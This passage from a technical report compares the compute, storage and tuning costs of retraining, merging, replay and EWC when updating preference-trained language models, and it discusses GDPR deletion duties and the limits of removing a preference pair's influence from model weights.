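To turn pairs into money, assume that each pair has about 2,000 tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and running DPO's frozen reference model takes another two. For an eight-billion-parameter policy, one pair therefore needs

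$$8 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 2{,}000 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{14}$$

operations, or about one second on a GPU that sustains 128 trillion operations per second. Merging then takes about 280 GPU-hours over the ten rounds and full retraining about 1,530. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the difference is $2,500.

Human labels at $1 each would cost $1 million over the same ten rounds. For a model with 50 times as many weights, full retraining would cost about $125,000 more than merging, still far less than the labels. Saving computation is therefore a fairly weak reason to merge when people label the data, but it matters more when another model supplies the labels cheaply.

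Full retraining can also take less computation than the table shows. The reference model never changes, so the developer can save its log-probability for each response and reuse it in later rounds. The reference model then processes 1.0 million pairs instead of 5.5 million, which cuts the total computation by about a fifth.

### Training the policy can cost more than training the reward model

The table covers all of the policy's training with DPO, but only the reward model's training with RLHF. With RLHF, the developer still has to train the policy against the new rewards, even after merging reward models.

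The four-round simulation described earlier, from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), shows how large the policy's share of the computation can be. In each round, the policy trained for 6,000 steps on batches of 32 responses, or 192,000 responses counting repeats. Each reward model trained for five passes over its data. Over four rounds, that came to 20,000 pairs when using only the latest data and 50,000 when pooling.

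Pooling therefore added 30,000 pairs, or 60,000 responses, for the 70-million-parameter reward model. The 410-million-parameter policy processed 768,000 responses. If computation is proportional to model size times the number of responses, pooling added only about 1.3 percent to the computation needed to update the policy. Its share of total computation was smaller, because the policy also had to generate its responses. Merging would have saved very little computation and produced a worse reward model, since pooling gave the best results in that simulation.

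For each random seed and configuration, four rounds of all three RLHF steps took about 35 hours on one A100 GPU. Scoring the policy's test responses with the larger gold model took another 18 hours. A developer comparing methods should allow time for this kind of testing as well as training.

Generating responses can take up most of the training time. Wu and colleagues measured a method that trains an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own responses, and sampling those responses took about 90 percent of each step. As a rough illustration, suppose a developer trains the policy on 200,000 responses per round, the number in 100,000 preference pairs. If updating the weights takes as long as training on those pairs and sampling takes 90 percent of the total time, each round takes as long as training on a million pairs.

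Ten such rounds add the equivalent of 10 million pairs. The total is 11.0 million with merged reward models and 15.5 million with full retraining, so full retraining takes only 1.4 times as much computation. However, the Qwen model was writing long mathematical reasoning, and short chat answers would take less time to sample.

An ensemble of reward models also takes more memory when scoring responses. After ten rounds, an ensemble of eight-billion-parameter models would need 160 GB for its weights, compared with 16 GB for one averaged or retrained model.

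### Stored text is small, but stored logits are not

These sizes are for an eight-billion-parameter model with two bytes per number, except where the table gives another size:

| Stored item | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One model checkpoint | 8 billion × 2 bytes | 16 GB |
| Diagonal Fisher information | 8 billion × 2 bytes | 16 GB |
| Rank-16 LoRA adapter on all linear layers | 41.9 million × 2 bytes | 84 MB |
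| 100,000 preference pairs | 100,000 × 8 KB | 0.8 GB |
| All logits for 100,000 tokens | 100,000 × 128,256 × 2 bytes | 26 GB |
| The 100 highest logits for 100,000 tokens | 100,000 × 100 × 6 bytes | 60 MB |

The adapter is small because LoRA represents the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with $d$ inputs and $k$ outputs, a rank-16 adapter has $16(d+k)$ weights instead of $dk$. In Llama-3.1-8B, the inputs and outputs of the seven matrices in each layer add up to 81,920, so an adapter for all 32 layers has $16 \times 81{,}920 \times 32$, or about 41.9 million, weights.

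Full retraining needs less storage than EWC. After ten rounds, it requires 24 GB, with 16 GB for the starting model and 8 GB for preference pairs. EWC requires 32 GB, with 16 GB for the old weights and 16 GB for the Fisher information, even when the developer combines all earlier penalties into one. During training, the developer also has to keep these 32 GB in GPU memory or move them in and out of it, which is more demanding than storing them on disk.

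More accurate versions of the Fisher information need more storage. The full matrix for eight billion weights would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries and fill 128 million terabytes. Wu and colleagues used a compromise called KFAC, which describes each weight matrix's curvature with one table for its inputs and one for its outputs. For Llama-3.1-8B, these tables would need nearly 50 GB. In their test with invented facts, KFAC protected old skills as well as the diagonal version did while cancelling a tenth as many directions of change.

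Merging by interpolation needs the old and new checkpoints, 32 GB in total, and the developer can delete both afterwards. Methods that keep every round's weight change need more storage with each round. The starting model and ten full-size changes take up 176 GB, or about 17 GB if the changes are stored as LoRA adapters. MagMax can avoid this growth by keeping only the largest change so far for each weight.

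A replay buffer is smaller than any of these checkpoints. Ten thousand pairs take up 80 MB, and they do not need to stay in memory. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* kept its old text on disk and loaded examples in the background before they were needed, so it did not have to limit the buffer's size.

Logit distillation is the exception. At 2,000 tokens per pair, 100,000 tokens is only 50 pairs, so saving every logit for a buffer of 10,000 pairs would take about 5.1 terabytes. This may still be affordable for a broad norm such as refusing harmful requests, for which 50 stored examples were nearly enough. For a larger buffer, there are two cheaper options:

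- **Save only the highest logits.** The top 100 for each token, with their positions in the vocabulary, would take up about 12 GB for 10,000 pairs. Wu and colleagues used the top 100 when they trained a model to match a teacher's outputs, though the teacher computed them during training.
- **Recompute the logits.** The developer keeps the old 16 GB checkpoint and runs it on the stored pairs. This takes about a third as much computation as training on those pairs.

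For a reward model, the scores for 100,000 pairs fit in less than a megabyte.

### Tuning can cost more than training

Merging may save the most computation when the developer chooses settings. After one training run, the developer can try many merge coefficients without training again, whereas each new replay share or penalty strength requires a new run. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues had to train separately for each of nine learning rates but could vary the strength of the merge afterwards.

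Suppose the developer tries five settings in every round after the first. Replay with 10,000 old pairs then processes

$$100{,}000 + 9 \times 5 \times 110{,}000 = 5.05 \text{ million}$$

pairs, almost as many as full retraining without tuning. EWC processes 4.6 million. If the developer tunes only in the second round and then keeps the same setting, replay needs 1.53 million and EWC about 1.4 million. But a setting that works for one round may not suit the next, since forgetting depends on both the datasets and their order.

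Full retraining does not need a setting to control forgetting, but the developer still has to choose a learning rate and perhaps a mixture of datasets. Merging also requires tuning the learning rate, because models whose weights differ too much may not merge well.

Testing a merged model on stored preference pairs takes little computation, because the model only has to score existing responses. Testing five coefficients on 1,000 pairs from each dataset so far would take 270,000 pair evaluations over the ten rounds. Scoring a pair takes about a quarter as much computation as DPO training on it, so the tests would take about as much computation as training on 67,500 pairs. Replay and EWC need the same tests in addition to their extra training runs.

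Tests that require a model to generate new answers take much more computation. Wu and colleagues had each model attempt 111 new mathematics problems 16 times, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt, or up to 57 million tokens per model. One pass over the 1,533 training examples would process at most 28 million tokens, since each example is limited to 18,000. Testing a merged model can therefore involve more text than a full pass over the new data.

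Merging still needs examples that test the earlier norms. Keeping 1,000 pairs from each of nine earlier datasets adds up to 9,000, almost the size of the replay buffer in the cost table. A developer who can legally keep these pairs for testing might be able to replay some of them instead, as long as separate pairs remain for the test. A developer who has to delete all the original pairs can write new test prompts, which is fairly easy for a known refusal rule but harder for a subtle preference that nobody wrote down.

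### Why a developer may have to delete preference pairs

Preference pairs often come from real conversations. Someone who asks about taking ibuprofen may mention a name, a diagnosis and other medicines. Removing the account number does not make such a prompt anonymous if the remaining details could identify the person.

In the European Union, Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in the wording published by the Carter Center, allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form "for no longer than is necessary for the purposes" of its use. It allows longer storage for public-interest archives, research and statistics, with safeguards. Training a commercial product may not count as research.

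People can also ask an organisation to delete their data. The UK's version of the rule, reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, covers data that is no longer necessary and data that the organisation has no other legal ground to use once someone withdraws consent. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, lists exceptions that include freedom of expression, legal obligations, some research and legal claims.

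Many companies rely on their "legitimate interests" instead of consent. They must then show that they need the data and that their interests outweigh the person's rights. The European Data Protection Board, which works to keep national regulators' use of the GDPR consistent, explains this test in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). As part of the test, companies must consider whether they could achieve the same aim in a less intrusive way.

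This could make the evidence on forgetting legally relevant. If a buffer of 10,000 pairs, or a merge, preserves a norm as well as a million pairs, the developer has a weaker case for keeping all million. The case is stronger if pooling gives a clearly better reward model. The opinion does not discuss replay, so this is an inference from the general test.

Licences can add further duties. France's data protection regulator, CNIL, recommends in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that the licence for a shared dataset require its users to carry out later corrections and deletions. A developer who bought preference pairs from another company might therefore have to delete some of them years later. The developer would need records of which dataset version each pair came from and which replay buffers contain copies, and keeping those records may cost far more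 than storing the data.

Some of these problems are avoidable. The EDPB's opinion suggests masking names and email addresses or replacing them with invented ones. This should suit many preference pairs, because the user's name rarely affects which answer is better. Health details are harder to remove, since the right answer may depend on them. Developers can also write artificial prompts to teach a known norm, although these may miss situations that real users bring up.

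CNIL also considers the opposite problem, where deleting identifying details makes it impossible to find one person's records. A company that no longer needs those details does not have to keep them just to answer future requests. But if the person provides extra information, such as a username, the company may then be able to find the records.

### Deleting a pair does not remove its influence

Training on a preference pair changes the model's weights, and deleting the file afterwards does not reverse that change. The EDPB says training data may be "absorbed" in a model's parameters and some of it may be extractable. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of obtaining personal data from it, through either a deliberate attack or ordinary use. Regulators have to assess this case by case.

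The developer cannot simply subtract one pair's effect, because each training step starts from the weights left by the step before. If the model has reached the minimum of its average loss over $N$ pairs, removing pair $i$ would move that minimum by approximately

$$\frac{1}{N} H^{-1} g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on that pair and $H$ is the matrix of the average loss's curvatures. Computing $g_i$ requires the pair itself, so the developer would have to do it before deleting the file. The full matrix $H$ is as large as the full Fisher matrix and equally impractical to store. Real training also usually stops before the exact minimum. CNIL mentions methods that track the influence of individual examples, but treats them as research.

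The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), open for comment until 30 October 2026, still stated that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. The draft adds that unlearning algorithms could become an alternative to retraining if those algorithms can guarantee deletion. It covers data collected from other organisations' websites, not a company's own user data, but model weights retain both in the same way.

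Merging does not by itself dilute an old preference pair's influence. The new model starts as a copy of the old one, so both contain the pair's effect. If later training doesn't change that effect, averaging the two models preserves all of it. Stored logits and EWC's Fisher values can also carry the pair's influence, because they come from a model trained on it.

Suppose that after round ten, a developer needs to remove the influence of a pair from round three. The work depends on the method:

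- **Full retraining:** Delete the pair and start again from the common starting model. If another round is due soon, this adds no training, though the current model still reflects the pair until then.
- **Sequential training with merging or EWC:** Return to the checkpoint from the end of round two and repeat rounds three to ten. This takes about 800,000 pairs, and the developer must have kept both that checkpoint and eight rounds of data.
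- **Separate adapters merged afterwards:** Retrain the round-three adapter on its remaining 99,999 pairs and repeat the merge. If the other round-three pairs are gone, leave that adapter out.

A developer who merges sequentially and deletes every old preference pair stores less personal data, but can no longer rebuild the model without one person's data. Keeping separate adapters confines a pair's direct influence to one round's adapter, provided that every adapter was trained from the same starting model. Even then, the pair may have influenced a policy whose answers appear in later preference data, and retraining the adapter or the whole model does not remove that indirect influence.

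The law does not require retraining after every request. CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the cost and environmental impact of retraining. Output filters are a cheaper but imperfect alternative. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, CNIL also accepts periodic retraining, so one run can handle several requests.

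The consequences are more serious if the developer had no legal basis for using the data. Under the EDPB's opinion, regulators can order the developer to delete part of the dataset or, if that is not possible and the order is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. They can consider whether the developer is able to retrain. A developer with clean, well-labelled preference data and the original starting model can realistically comply by retraining, but one who kept only the merged weights may have to give up the model.
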